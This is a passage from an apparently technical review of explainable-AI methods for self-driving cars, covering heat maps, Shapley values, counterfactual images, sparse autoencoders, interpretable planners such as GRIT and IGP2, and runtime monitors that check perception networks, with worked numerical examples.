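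Later work has found gaps in ISO/PAS 8800, but explanations would not fill all of them. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the document assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards and written safety requirements for the whole system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a related criticism about Level 3 vehicles. A company may know how many serious collisions it can accept per hundred million kilometres, but it still has to work out how often the pedestrian detector may fail, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this has already been done. The calculation depends on figures that a heat map does not provide, such as how often pedestrians step out and how many camera images in a row the detector can miss before the car brakes too late.

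*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) analyses the hazard of delayed steering in vehicles that use large language models, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. One of its two main concerns is latency, the time a model takes to respond. Explanations might help engineers understand a delay, but they would not make the model faster.

On other points the document strengthens the case for XAI. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, note that it lists explainability among the safety-related properties of AI, in an annex that offers only guidance. They add that its main text requires engineers to identify the faults and shortcomings that can lead to an AI error. Explanation methods might help with that, but Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work at NVIDIA, argue that the popular SHAP method produces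 the wrong type of evidence for this purpose.

Existing assurance now addresses learned systems, so the argument has to rest on a weaker premise, that the guidance leaves each company to build its own argument and some of the evidence is hard to get. This gap justifies using explanations only if they can supply the missing evidence, which depends on the other three premises.

### What would support the other three premises

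Premise 2, that explanation methods reveal why a system acts, needs evidence from experiments on the driving system itself. Engineers could repeat the erasure test on several hundred dusk scenes. In each scene, they would remove the object that the explanation gives as the cause of braking, then restore it and remove something that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the method is faithful, the first change should usually affect the braking and the second should not. The scenes would have to include some where the car failed, since those matter most for safety. Such tests are imperfect because the network may react to traces of the editing.

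Kuznietsov and colleagues themselves warn against treating a feature's importance as its causal effect, because importance scores can often change without changing the network's output. They also write that auxiliary explanations from Shapley values, attention maps and similar methods are neither consistent nor necessarily correct. More promising evidence comes from Motional, a self-driving car company that worked with MIT to test an explanation method called CW-Net in a real car on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. Motional describes the explanations as causally faithful, but this is the developer's own account, and the car ran an earlier, experimental version of the company's learned planner.

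Premise 3, that someone can use the information in time, is easier to satisfy for some uses than for others. An engineer may have months to study a fault, but a passenger in the dusk scene has less than a second and a half to read a message, understand that the car is wrong and stop it, which is not realistic. Each use therefore needs its own trial. For "explain to enhance", researchers could give two teams of engineers the same faulty network, give explanations to only one team, and compare how many real faults each finds and how much time it spends on false leads. For "explain to control", they could compare how often drivers prevent a simulated crash with and without explanations.

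The review's summary tables list user studies for only seven methods, none of them in monitoring or auxiliary explanations. In one of the larger studies, by Gyevnar and colleagues, more than 200 people evaluated generated explanations of driving against human-written ones. Another, by Omeiza and colleagues, measured how well people understood the system and how accountable they thought it was. These studies do not show that better understanding reduced crashes or exposed more faults, though it might lead to safer decisions.

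Premise 4, that no other evidence does the same job, requires comparing explanations with the alternatives. If explanations expose a dangerous fault, engineers might have found it anyway by spending the same time and money on more varied tests. Kuznietsov and colleagues call testing and uncertainty estimates necessary too, but they do not compare what each contributes. The strongest support for the premise would be a claim that a safety case must include and that engineers cannot back up without knowing why the network acts as it does. One sound safety case for a learned driving system that relied only on tests, road records and independent safeguards would refute the premise, though explanations might still be useful.

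## Using explanations to find faults before release

Before release, engineers can rerun a driving network on altered inputs as often as they like. A fair test of the main explanation methods is whether they can reveal that a network passes every dusk test because it has learned to brake between parked vans. Such a network would not stop for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a hedge.

### Heat maps

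A common way to make a heat map is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It works on feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers inside an image network. A high number in a cell means that some learned pattern is present in that part of the picture. Engineers run the network on the dusk image and choose the output they want to explain, here the braking command y. They then compute gradients, which measure how much y would rise if a number in a grid rose slightly. The average gradient over a grid is that grid's weight:

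w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of grid k, and the sum runs over all Z cells. The heat in each cell is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative totals set to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose only two grids matter. One has a value of 4 at the pedestrian and a weight of 0.5, which gives a heat of 2. The other has a value of 3 at the vans and a weight of 2, which gives a heat of 6. The heat on the vans is three times the heat on the pedestrian, which gives the engineers a reason to suspect the fault.

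Real maps are harder to read. The cells are large, so a pedestrian who has just stepped out may share one with a van. Setting negative totals to zero also hides anything that pushed against braking, such as a green light. And a hot patch shows which place mattered but not why. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* that numerical scores of this kind miss the meaning of a driving scene and are often hard to understand.

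Heat maps are easier to use when engineers already know what to look for. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes a steering network that researchers adapted to Australian highways, where traffic keeps left. They tested whether training on mirrored images first would help, and used heat maps to check how this changed which parts of the road the network relied on.

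A faulty saliency map is hard to spot if it highlights something plausible, such as the road edge. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks, which *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) recounts for driving networks. One compares a trained network's maps with those of a network whose parameters are random. The other compares them with the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change, they can't reflect what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which traces an output back to individual pixels, failed. Its maps did not depend on the parameters in the higher layers, so they could outline a pedestrian sharply even if those layers had learned nothing.

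A map can pass this test by depending on the network's parameters and still point to the wrong cause. In a harder test, Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed. Several methods did little better than a random ranking, according to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). Other researchers could alter a map by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Deletion tests are also flawed, because their results depend on how large a patch the researchers remove and what they put in its place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* is about breast scans, but an engineer who removes a pedestrian from a street image has to make the same choices.

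Fewer tests have been done on driving planners. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied a planner called GTRS and warned that its heat maps may be deceptive. The way the network processes its wide camera image tends to produce strong signals in the centre of the map, which can hide the real ones. The centre of a forward-facing camera's image is usually the road ahead, so the error looks like sensible driving.

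Attention weights can also mislead because the network multiplies each weight by a content value and adds up the results, so a large weight has little effect when the content value is small. For example, if vans have a weight of 0.7 and a content value of 0.1, they contribute 0.07, while a pedestrian with a weight of 0.2 and a content value of 3 contributes 0.6. A picture of the weights alone would highlight the vans, even though the pedestrian contributes more.

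### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. In a driving network the players are input features and the payout is the output. For a feature f, with n features in all, the formula is

φ_f = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ M(S with f) − M(S) ]

S is each possible group of the other features, |S| is its size, and M is the model's output when it has only those features. The Shapley value is the average change in output from adding f, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

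Two features are enough to work through by hand. Suppose the network brakes as follows, as a percentage of full braking:

| Features present | Braking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Pedestrian only | 30 |
| Vans only | 50 |
| Both | 90 |

With two features, both bracketed weights are one half.

- Pedestrian: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 50) = 30
- Vans: ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 50

The two values add up to 80, the full rise from 10 to 90. The vans' value is larger than the person's, which reveals the fault.

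Problems arise in the rows where something is missing. A network needs a complete input, so the software must fill the gap with values from other scenes, and how it does this can change the answer. For example, a better network might ignore vans, braking at 90 for a pedestrian and at 10 otherwise. If half of the recorded scenes contain both a pedestrian and vans, and the other half contain neither, its average braking is 50.

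If the software fills in the pedestrian without regard to the vans, the average braking stays at 50 when only the vans are known, so the vans get 0 and the pedestrian gets 40. If it draws only on scenes that match what is known, every scene with vans also has a pedestrian, and the braking for "vans only" is 90. Each feature then gets ½ × (90 − 50) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 20, so the vans receive half the credit even though the network doesn't use them. The first method avoids this error, but it relies on the network's output for scenes with vans and no pedestrian, which never occur in the recordings.

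Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, faced this problem when they studied why object detectors miss road users. They ran three detectors on 36,000 images from Boston and Singapore and recorded which road users each one found. They described every road user by 22 facts, including its distance, its size in the image and how much of it was hidden. Because overlapping facts blur Shapley values, they dropped seven. They then trained their surrogate model, a random forest (a set of decision trees), to predict from the remaining 15 whether a detector would find a given road user.

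The forest correctly predicted whether a detector called RetinaNet would find a road user 82.6 per cent of the time. But RetinaNet found 69 per cent of the road users in this test, so always guessing "found" would have been right that often. More usefully, the forest correctly predicted 72.6 per cent of the misses. Shapley values then showed how each feature affected a single prediction. One pedestrian, whom RetinaNet did find, scored 0.60, compared with the forest's average of 0.63. Being close and fully in the picture raised the score, while being a pedestrian and looking small lowered it.

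The study revealed weaknesses that matter for the dusk scene. All three detectors found road users seen from the side about 20 percentage points less often than those seen from the front or back, and a pedestrian crossing the road is side-on to the car. They also found adults roughly 10 per cent more often than children. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite separate research in which detectors were more likely to miss children and people with darker skin.

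Ponn and colleagues discovered the detector's problems with side-on road users and children by sorting road users into groups and counting how many the detector found. Any test team with good labels could do the same without an explanation method. The Shapley values added a breakdown for each road user and a ranking of the factors. The type of road user and how much of it was hidden ranked highest, and rain ranked lowest.

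That ranking depends on the recordings. Glare ranked as unimportant, but Ponn and colleagues point out that the images included no strong glare. The forest also uses only the 15 facts, so it would miss an attack that changed a few pixels, because the facts would stay the same. Ponn and colleagues suggest using the weak spots to choose difficult scenes for testing and approving vehicles, which seems a good use for them.

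### A low score and a car cutting in

Shapley values can also lead engineers to remove an input that the car needs. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Cui and colleagues, who applied SHAP, the common software for estimating these values, to a learned agent that followed the car in front. The agent's five inputs were the gap between the cars and the forward and sideways speed of each. It could slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and it was rewarded for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision. The gap and the two forward speeds had the largest average Shapley values for all three actions. The values for the sideways speeds were close to zero, and Atakishiyev and colleagues infer that engineers could remove those two inputs.

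This may be fine for following a car that stays in its lane, but it does not carry over to a car that cuts in. Suppose the agent's output is simply a weighted sum of its inputs. If the software fills in missing inputs independently, the Shapley value of an input x with weight w is

φ = w × (x − average x)

A lead car that keeps to its lane might drift sideways at 0.05 metres a second, so the Shapley value for its sideways speed is tiny even if the weight w is large. A car cutting in might move sideways at 1 metre a second, and the Shapley value for the same agent would then be about 20 times as large. A low average can therefore simply result from a test in which no car cut in.

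Losing this information could leave the car several metres closer to another vehicle when it starts braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres a second, and a slower car in the next lane is travelling at 15. The slower car starts to move across at 1 metre a second, with its side 0.9 metres from the lane line. A system that uses sideways speed can begin braking 0.9 seconds before the slower car crosses the line. If the system waits until the crossing to brake, the gap shrinks by 9 metres in that time.

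Cui's agent received data only on the car in front, so it may have had no warning of a car still in the next lane. But once that car has entered the lane, its sideways speed helps distinguish a driver settling in from one crossing to an exit. Engineers who want to drop the two inputs should retrain the agent without them and compare crashes in test scenes that include many cut-ins.

### Counterfactual images

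A more direct way to expose the van fault is to change the picture. To find a counterfactual for an image x, a method searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ × error(M(x′), wanted decision)

where M(x′) is the network's decision on the altered image and λ sets how much the search cares about changing the decision compared with keeping the picture the same. If the search could change any pixel, it would often find a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision and means nothing to a person. Practical methods therefore use an image generator that keeps the scene realistic. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene and changes the look of chosen regions, such as the colour of a traffic light. OCTET can also move objects.

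In the edit described earlier, Li and colleagues turned "stop" into "go" by removing the pedestrian, without an open-ended search. Engineers would need a second edit to find the van fault. If the car still brakes with the pedestrian erased, they restore the pedestrian and erase the vans. If the car then drives on, they have found the fault. This is much better evidence than a heat map, though it covers only one scene.

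In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of editing. They trained an end-to-end planner that uses one front camera, then used an image-editing model to change the camera image while keeping the car's past motion and intended route fixed. In one example, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. They acknowledge that imperfect edits could distort the results.

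### Failures described in one line

Engineers can also search for crashes in simulation, but a crash in a simulator is a long list of positions and speeds. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted descriptions short enough to read. In their formal language, signal temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". One of their results was

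□[0, 0.36] a_maj

The formula means that the oncoming car accelerates hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds. In this scene, the test car turns left across the oncoming car's path and normally clears the junction in time. When the oncoming car accelerated this way, 96.8 per cent of simulated runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8 per cent under a standard method that only makes unusual behaviour more common.

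To find such formulas, the program starts with 1,000 random ones and simulates traffic that fits each. It favours those that make crashes likely, then mixes and alters them for 30 rounds. In a second version of the left turn, the program found that the test car, which was programmed to rely on turn signals, crashed when the oncoming driver signalled a turn but went straight on.

The formulas help engineers decide what to fix first. In the traffic model that Corso and Kochenderfer used, hard acceleration has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each time step. The first crash requires it in two consecutive steps, a one-in-a-million event. A misleading turn signal is a single 1-in-1,000 event, so it deserves attention sooner. These odds are assumptions, and real drivers may well forget their turn signals more often.

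Some of the formulas are less helpful. In a scene with a pedestrian on a crossing, the best one fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 metres per second squared in one direction and −0.026 in the other. It caused a crash every time, but few people could learn much from the numbers without seeing the simulation.

The test car in these experiments ran on written rules, so once engineers knew about the turn signal, they could find the rule and change it. The search treats the car as a black box, so it could also be used on a neural network. But the formula would describe only what the other road users did. Engineers would know when the network crashes but not why, and would probably respond by adding similar scenes to the training data.

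### Features inside the network

Since 2025, researchers have begun to look inside driving networks for parts that people can interpret. One older approach uses concept vectors. To find the vector for "pedestrian", engineers average the network's internal activations over scenes with a pedestrian and over scenes without one, then subtract the second average from the first. They have to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

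A sparse autoencoder does not need that list. It is a small extra network that rewrites the internal numbers x as a longer or differently arranged list z, in which only a few entries are active at once:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc × x)), x̂ = W_dec × z

W_enc and W_dec are tables of numbers, trained to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Ideally, each entry of z, called a feature, then stands for one thing that a person can recognise by looking at the scenes where it is most active.

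Gagvani and colleagues found groups of features that matched left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving. From these groups they could recover the intended route with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The high accuracy is not very surprising, because the planner receives the route as an input. The camera image alone accounted for only 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its combination with the route and past motion accounted for another 18.5 per cent.

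They also tested whether features that respond to red lights, stop signs or added pedestrians make the car brake. They turned each feature up and reran the planner. Braking changed in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. A feature's response was only weakly correlated with its effect on braking (0.17). An engineer who finds a feature that responds to pedestrians therefore can't assume that the car uses it to stop for them.

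Motzkus and Bernhard saw a similar gap in GTRS. In a scene they examined closely, the most active features were quite different from those that most affected the chosen path. They also found a fault much like the one involving the parked vans. A feature for a car close ahead influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. In another planner, iPAD, removing the rear camera image left the features unchanged, so the camera seemed to contribute nothing. Both findings are useful to know before release, and an overall driving score would not have revealed them.

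### Whether an explanation has led to a repair

Motzkus and Bernhard also came closest to repairing a fault. They looked for features that lowered several of GTRS's scores at once, found one, and added two others that closely tracked it. They switched off all three without retraining GTRS and measured the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes.

| NAVSIM score | Before | After |
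|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had made the planner slightly worse, so the fairer comparison is with the original planner's overall score of 0.524. The improvement is still substantial, but progress fell by about 16 per cent, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to crash. It would help to know how the planner would score if engineers just made it more cautious or switched off three features at random. Motzkus and Bernhard also chose the features for their effect on the scores rather than from an understanding of what they represented. The repair was guided by measurements inside the network, which only partly fits what people mean by an explanation.

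Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, came closer to using readable features. They studied networks that predict both how a scene will develop and how to drive, and grouped related features into blocks. In two simulated scenes where the car would have hit a truck, they prevented the collision by changing a block linked to cars in one scene and a block linked to roads in the other. However, they had searched for changes that worked on those same two scenes, and each test covered a single four-second plan. The changes were also 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the network's original activity at that layer. They present the result as preliminary, and it provides little evidence about whether the same changes would make the car safer elsewhere.

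Gagvani and colleagues used readable features as inputs to a small add-on that corrects the planner's choice of path. This brought the chosen path 3.44 per cent closer to the one the human driver took. The add-on achieved 80 per cent of that gain when it used the network's raw internal numbers instead, so most of the benefit did not depend on the readable features. The add-on also worked without anyone reading the features. The test only compared paths with recordings, so it could not show whether the car would have had fewer crashes.

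No published study appears to describe engineers reading an explanation, repairing the fault it revealed and then measuring fewer errors in a car on the road. Companies may have unpublished cases, since few publish their debugging. The public evidence so far shows that these methods can expose suspicious behaviour, and that changing a network's internal features can improve a benchmark score.

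## Interpretable planners and monitors inside the vehicle

Engineers can build interpretable components into the vehicle, either to make some of its decisions or to check those of a neural network. They may do this because explaining a trained neural network leaves the network itself opaque.

### Trees that predict where other drivers are going

Before pulling out of a side road, a self-driving car has to predict whether an approaching driver will turn off or carry straight on. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) built *GRIT*, a system of decision trees, for this task. Each tree covers one possible goal, such as the exit on the left, and uses facts a person can understand, including the other car's speed, lane, angle within the lane and distance from the goal.

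A tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at each branch. In a tree for driving straight on at a German junction, being in the correct lane has a weight of 1.97, and pointing more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left has a weight of 0.30. These two real weights, with invented weights of 0.10 and 1.01 for the other branches, are enough for a small example:

| Position of the other car | Calculation | Likelihood for "straight on" |
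|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane | 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Correct lane, pointing left | 0.5 × 1.97 × 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correct lane, not pointing left | 0.5 × 1.97 × 1.01 | 0.99 |

The system then multiplies the likelihood for each goal by how common that goal was in the training data and scales the results to add up to 1.

An engineer might want to prove that being in the correct lane never lowers the likelihood if everything else stays the same. The small tree has only two cases to check. For a car pointing left, the likelihood rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and for any other car it rises from 0.05 to 0.99. The property therefore holds for every speed, distance and angle, including combinations that nobody has tested.

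The real trees are up to seven levels deep, so Brewitt and colleagues used an automated solver called Z3. They translated each tree into logical statements and added the opposite of the property they wanted to prove. If the solver finds that the statements cannot all be true, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns input values that break the property. Each check took about 65 milliseconds per tree.

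The correct-lane property held for 43 of the 47 trees. In one exception, a car was in the wrong lane for a turn but moving slowly, which is a reasonable sign that it might turn anyway. Another property applied to a stopped car with no stationary car in front of it. An oncoming car blocking its way to a goal should never make that goal less likely, because the stopped car's driver may be waiting to cross. This held for 44 trees.

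The solver also found a case where the system predicted a left turn for a car in the straight-on lane. Brewitt and colleagues consider the prediction sensible because the car is slow, decelerating and pointing slightly left. But the solver returned a speed of 0 and an acceleration of −1, and a stationary car cannot be slowing down. The solver doesn't account for physics unless engineers add it, so some counterexamples may never occur on a road. For this lane, Brewitt and colleagues could prove only that the system always assigns a probability above 0.2 to going straight on. This guarantee is weak, but it means the planner's input will always include the possibility that the car goes straight on.

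These proofs cover the trees but not the facts fed into them. Those facts came from drone recordings of traffic, whereas a car would have to get them from its own perception network. If perception puts the other car in the wrong lane, the prediction may be wrong even though every proof holds. The trees were also specific to four sites, so a new junction would need new ones.

### Searching through named manoeuvres

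A planner can be readable too. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe IGP2, which chooses among actions with names such as "continue", "change left", "exit right" and "stop". It first estimates the goals of other drivers by assuming that they drive sensibly. For each possible goal, it scores the best route the driver could have taken (r_best) and the best route that includes what the driver has actually done (r_actual). The likelihood of the goal is

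L = exp(r_actual − r_best)

Suppose a driver slows down before an exit. If the driver is going straight on, slowing is wasteful and carries a penalty of 2 points, so L is about 0.14. If the driver is leaving, the penalty is only 0.1 points, and L is about 0.90. With no other information, the probability that the driver is leaving is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.14), or about 87 per cent.

Once a second, IGP2 runs 30 simulations of what could happen next, each up to five actions deep, and picks the action with the best result. An engineer can follow the search and see, for example, that the car entered a roundabout because another car already in the roundabout would probably leave before reaching it.

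In simulation, this made the car less hesitant. Merging through a queue took 10.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.8 for a version that always waited for priority traffic to pass. A simple lane-change scene showed almost no difference. Albrecht and colleagues also tested IGP2 with drivers who slowed down as if to exit or stop and then suddenly accelerated. A version that considered only each driver's most likely goal collided in 2 to 3 per cent of these runs, while the full version had no collisions.

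The simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 used to interpret them, which made the test easier than one in real traffic. When Brewitt and colleagues ran IGP2's goal recognition on recorded traffic, it failed to find any route to the driver's true goal in about 10 per cent of samples at one junction, and so gave that goal a probability of zero. It was also too slow to run in real time. *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a planner that still searches over named actions but uses a learned model to predict other vehicles' behaviour. Engineers can see which actions such a planner compared, but its choice among them depends on the learned model's predictions.

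### Limiting what a network can do

A third approach lets a network drive but restricts its output. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a controller by Zheng and colleagues that projects the network's output onto a safe set, meaning the set of commands that satisfy written safety rules. In its simplest form, projection replaces the network's command u_net with the closest safe one:

u = the value in the safe set that minimises (u − u_net)²

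Suppose the rule is to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The safety margin is the gap minus twice the car's speed, and it may shrink by no more than half its current value each second. The car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 44 metres behind a car travelling at 18, so its margin is 44 − 40 = 4 metres and may shrink by 2 metres a second. With acceleration a, the margin changes by (18 − 20) − 2a metres a second, so a can be at most 0. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the projection changes it to 0. At a gap of 42 metres, the limit would be −0.5 and the car would have to slow down.

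The log records which rule changed the command and by how much, but not why the network issued a command to accelerate. The calculation is only as accurate as the measured gap.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff) applies a similar restriction to lane changes. The software calculates every position other vehicles could occupy and allows only manoeuvres that avoid them. If no safe action exists, a verified fail-safe controller takes over.

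Safety rules can be hard to read as well. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a hierarchy of decision trees to explain a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. On a three-lane motorway where the car could also change speed, one tree grew large because of special cases, such as moving into the right-hand lane and braking just in time. Adding a custom condition for those cases makes the tree much smaller, but defining it requires enough knowledge of the task.

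### Whether to use a black box at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that engineers should design interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and complains that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative. The argument clearly applies to driving, because an explanation that approximates a network can be wrong about the decision that causes a fatal crash, whereas an interpretable planner can be checked by reading the rules it used to decide.

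The usual objection is that interpretable systems drive worse than networks trained end to end, and that a car that is easier to understand but hits more people is worse overall. According to *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues, 2021), rule-based systems in particular have to be very cautious to stay safe, which limits their use in practice.

The evidence on planning and prediction is mixed. In the GRIT experiments, a neural network was the most accurate goal recogniser overall. The decision trees were about as accurate at two of the four sites and slightly less accurate at the others, perhaps because the network could use details of a car's movement that the trees' listed facts left out. Other results support Rudin. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to drive safely, extracted a decision tree from it and found that the tree was safer than the network.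 IGP2 shows that a readable planner need not be overly cautious. In 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard also found faults of the kind Rudin warns about, such as a planner that made no apparent use of its rear camera.

None of these studies tested a readable planner and an end-to-end network on the same routes with the same sensors, so they don't show which drives better. They also avoid perception, the hardest part of the problem. GRIT and IGP2 start with a list of vehicles and their positions, which a real car would need perception to produce. Rudin's argument is therefore fairly strong for the planner, where readable methods already come close, and much weaker for recognising a pedestrian in a dark coat from pixels.

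### Checking a network while it drives

If perception has to remain a neural network, a runtime monitor can check its output on the road. This is harder than monitoring ordinary software. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that in many systems a monitor can read the system's state and detect whether a rule has been broken. A perception monitor has no record of whether a pedestrian is really there, so it can instead look for disagreement between sensors, or for objects that appear and vanish from one moment to the next. Other monitors use methods from XAI.

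Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, check whether an object that a detector has labelled a person has a person's body parts. Their monitor crops the image to the detector's box and turns it into an edge drawing, so that colour and lighting matter less. A small network scores the drawing for a head, arm, torso, leg and hand, and for five car parts such as wheels and headlights. Another small network classifies the object using only those scores. If its answer differs from the detector's label, the monitor raises an alarm. This design is called a concept bottleneck, because the final decision has to pass through named concepts.

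With the edge-drawing step, the monitor's network classified people correctly 85 per cent of the time in simulated fog, compared with 35 per cent without it. In clear images, the step slightly reduced accuracy, from 89 per cent to 87.

Its success at catching errors depended heavily on extra training:

| False boxes on KITTI street scenes | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
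|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, before extra training | 1% | 83% |
| Pedestrians, after extra training | 95% | 72% |
| Cars, before extra training | 7% | 96% |
| Cars, after extra training | 56% | 81% |

The errors include misplaced boxes and detections of objects that do not exist. Keser and colleagues used examples of the same detector's mistakes for the extra training. That weakens one of the monitor's attractions, which is that engineers should be able to use it with any detector and keep it when the detector changes. Keser and colleagues also don't report whether the score for "leg" still corresponded to legs after this training.

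A concept score can track something other than the concept it is named for. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of bird recognition, explains that a score for "curved beak" may follow clues to the species elsewhere in the picture. The rest of the model then learns to use those clues through the score, and becomes more accurate than its named concepts can account for. One test is to cover the beak and see whether the score falls. Engineers could run the same test on a driving model by covering a pedestrian's legs in the image.

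The monitor's most serious limitation is that it examines only the boxes the detector has produced. If the detector misses the pedestrian at dusk, the monitor has no box to check. Keser and colleagues leave missed objects to future work. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) also checks person detections against finer detail about body parts. A monitor that searched the whole image for body parts could in principle find a pair of legs with no box around them.

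Hacker and Seewig (2023), in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, turn heat maps into a monitor for traffic signs. As Kuznietsov and colleagues describe it, the software covers one part of the sign at a time and records how much the network's answer changes. It then compares the resulting map with one stored in advance for that type of sign, using the distance

d = √( Σ (live heat − stored heat)² )

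summed over all the cells of the map. A large distance suggests that the network has recognised the sign from unusual evidence, such as a sticker or the background. The method needs many runs of the network for every sign. On an 8 by 8 grid it would take 64, plus one for the uncovered image.

This probably would not have caught the strip of tape that turned a 35 mph limit into 85. The stored map for an 85 sign presumably highlights the first digit, and a live map of the taped 3 might well highlight the same place. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) stores two maps for each class, one from clean images and one from images altered to fool the network. It flags a new image if its map is closer to the one from altered images. This gives the monitor a better reference for what an attack looks like, but the tests used general images, not road signs.

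Kuznietsov and colleagues also list Schmidt's decision tree as a monitor, although Schmidt and colleagues present it as the part that drives. They trained a network by reinforcement learning to keep safe distances, then trained a tree to imitate it. As a monitor, the tree would compare its decision with the planner's and flag a lane change that it would not make. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the learned driver avoids every catastrophic event under linearised dynamics, a simplified set of equations for vehicle motion that real tyres on a wet road do not follow exactly. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that the evaluation covered only lane changes.

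### What a false alarm costs

A monitor can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm. Suppose Keser's pedestrian monitor, after its extra training, checks 1,000 false boxes. It catches 950 and misses 50. Since only 72 per cent of its alarms are correct, it also flags about 370 boxes that correctly mark a person. If the car ignores every flagged box, it avoids 950 errors but also ignores about 370 real pedestrians. It would be safer for the car to keep treating a flagged box as a person until another sensor shows that nobody is there.

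An older monitor, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), raises an alarm when the activity inside a traffic sign network doesn't match any pattern recorded during training. It flagged 4.58 per cent of signs, and the network was wrong about 54.54 per cent of those. At that rate, a car that passed 1,000 signs would get about 46 alarms, and about 21 would be false. The monitor is useful to engineers looking for hard cases to study, but it raises far too many false alarms for a car to brake at each one.

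Dangerous errors are much rarer than these test errors, which makes the problem worse. A monitor that checks perception ten times a second on a motorway makes about a million checks in 28 hours. If ten of those checks involve a dangerous error, and the monitor catches nine of them and raises a false alarm in only one check in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, or 36 an hour.

Each false detection could cause a crash if the car responds by braking hard. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with another car 30 metres behind, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. When that driver starts braking, the gap has shrunk to about 23 metres and is closing at 9 metres a second, so the cars collide about 2.6 seconds later at a relative speed of 32 km/h. With a gap of 60 metres, both cars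 would stop without touching. Keser and colleagues also identify rear crashes as a hazard of false detections.

Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the car reacts, which adds 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres of travel at motorway speed. This would almost eliminate false alarms if they were random, but an odd shadow that triggers one will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Engineers can also have the car lift off the accelerator at the first alarm and brake only if another sensor also detects the hazard. The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards also depends on the road, because in a city at 40 km/h needless braking is less dangerous than on a motorway and a missed pedestrian is more likely.

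### SafeX and the independence of its layers

The SafeX framework combines many of these parts around its monitoring system. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe two ways to build it.

In one version of SafeX, perception, planning and control are all black boxes. Perception is paired with heat maps and a surrogate model like the random forest built by Ponn and colleagues. Keser's monitor checks pedestrian detections, and a decision tree like Schmidt's checks the planner. To answer questions about the plan, SafeX would use CEMA, which simulates alternative versions of a scene to find the causes of a decision.

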